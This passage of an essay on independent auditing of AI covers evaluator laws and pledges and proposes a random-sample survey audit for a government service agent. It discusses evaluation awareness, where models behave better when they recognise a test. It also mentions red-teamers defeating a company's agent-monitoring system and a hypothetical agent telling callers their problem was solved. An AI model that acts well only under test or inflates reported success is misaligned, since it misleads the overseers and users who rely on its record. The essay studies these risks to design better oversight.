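Private donors can remove evaluators' financial tie to the company, but they may stop giving, as the United States did with household surveys. A levy on AI companies, paid into a fund that assigns the evaluators, would be closer to the Gujarat design. A company could then be assigned a harsh evaluator it had not chosen.

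### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

Laws on outside evaluation are patchy, and several let the company choose its evaluator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. One way to comply is to sign a code of practice published in July 2025 and follow it, which includes having qualified independent evaluators test these models. The main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company searches early but can't find a suitable evaluator. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act mostly lets providers assess themselves.

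In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

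New York City went further, but only for hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The employers without reports may not all have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, but an outsider could not tell which ones had.

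The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, deals more directly with auditors' pay. Very large platforms must hire and pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they meet their duties, some of which concern recommendation algorithms. The fee must not depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. A platform therefore can't pay more for a clean report, but a firm could still soften its findings to keep the client for the remaining years. Random assignment of auditors addressed this problem in Gujarat.

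In the United States, AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though a company can abandon such a pledge whenever it wants. Anthropic cited the pledge in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company wrote that evaluators need expertise in testing the most capable models and must be independent, which rules out owning Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require it to redact some sensitive findings.

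The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants AI auditing to work more like financial auditing. It does not carry out audits itself, but it has proposed four levels of assurance, from limited testing by outsiders, roughly what companies already allow, to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. Buyers, insurers or governments could demand a particular level.

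Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits in this sense. An accountant compares a company's books with agreed rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this risk are often too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would have outside investigators produce new evidence first and set standards later. The disagreement matters most for the worst risks, because auditors can already state and test precise claims about ordinary uses, such as whether an AI hiring tool discriminates against job applicants.

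### Models that recognise a test

A household survey does not change whether a child has been vaccinated, but an AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the testing document released with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's August report acknowledges, as a limit of its safety argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised the same weakness in March in its review of an earlier Anthropic report.

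If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in ordinary use, then:

**misbehaviour found in tests = misbehaviour in ordinary use × share of tests the model does not recognise**

If a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate will be 1%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of its tests, the measured rate will be 0.2%, and the developer could honestly report a fivefold improvement where there was none. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things in it that it would not do in real work.

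Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and recorded nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen designed this deception, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

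Auditors can examine work the model has already done for real users, which is the equivalent of testing a car on ordinary roads. If they draw the sample after the tasks are finished, the model can't know during a task whether it will be included. A model that suspected any task might be sampled would have to behave well in all of them, which is what users want. The random repeat measurements in Gujarat worked on the same principle.

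This helps less when a model hides what it has done. If the model concealed a shortcut, the record of its work may look normal, so the auditor has to check the result too. Companies also use software to monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Reading users' conversations also raises privacy questions that a test does not, so people would have to agree to take part, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

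Asking staff about the effects of AI also avoids the problem, because a model can't change its behaviour in response to a questionnaire it never sees. But the survey has to be well designed. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's survey of its own staff gave little evidence about AI's contribution to research, because of the small sample and the way the company framed its questions.

### An audit built like a household survey

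Some companies already charge for AI per reported success. Intercom, a software firm, launched a customer-service agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each enquiry it resolved. An enquiry counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help, so the total could include customers who had given up.

A state labour department might buy a similar agent to answer questions about unemployment benefits, and pay the company $1 for each enquiry the company reports as resolved. If people make a million enquiries a month and the company reports 80% as resolved, it earns $800,000 a month.

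Every three months, the state's audit office draws 1,600 enquiries at random, four weeks after they ended. It draws them from the department's log of calls and logins, because the company could leave failures out of its own list. The agent cannot predict which enquiries the office will choose.

Interviewers phone the people who made the enquiries and ask whether they got an answer, whether they had to contact the department again, and whether any money due to them arrived. Some people will be satisfied with a wrong answer, so experienced caseworkers also work through 300 of the enquiries from the beginning, without seeing the agent's answers.

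Suppose interviewers reach 1,000 of the 1,600 people, and 620 of them had their problem resolved. The survey's estimate is 62%, with a margin of about 3 points either way. The 600 people who did not answer could differ from those who did, but even if the agent had resolved all 600 of their enquiries, the total would be 1,220 out of 1,600, or 76%, which is still below the company's 80%. If the company had reported 70%, the survey could not rule out that it was right, and the office would have to spend more on reaching people.

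The legislature pays for the surveys five years in advance, so that the department cannot cancel later surveys after an embarrassing result. The audit office assigns survey firms at random and pays them a fixed fee. A second firm re-interviews a tenth of the people, and the first firm earns a bonus if the answers match. If each sampled enquiry costs $50, four surveys a year cost $320,000, or about 3% of what the department pays the company based on the company's own reports.

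**The consequence.** The department stops paying by the company's count and uses the survey:

**monthly payment = $1 × number of enquiries × share resolved in the latest survey**

The company now earns $620,000 a month and gains nothing by marking more enquiries as resolved. If sampling error puts one survey 3 points too low, the company loses about $30,000 a month until the next survey, and an error in the other direction is just as likely. A fixed target would be harsher, because the same error could cost the company its whole payment. The department saves money when the survey result is low, which is a reason not to let its staff run the interviews.

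The audit office publishes the questionnaire, its methods and the answers with names removed. The company may ask the office to remove trade secrets, but the office decides what to remove and lists every removal.

The company could still try to influence the survey. Its agent might end each conversation by telling people their problem was solved, much as health workers in Jigawa filled in vaccination cards before a supervisor's visit. The caseworkers' review would catch some of this. A log of enquiries also leaves out anyone who gave up before reaching the agent. To find those people, the office would have to start from the population, as vaccination surveys do, and survey a random sample of residents who had recently lost their jobs.
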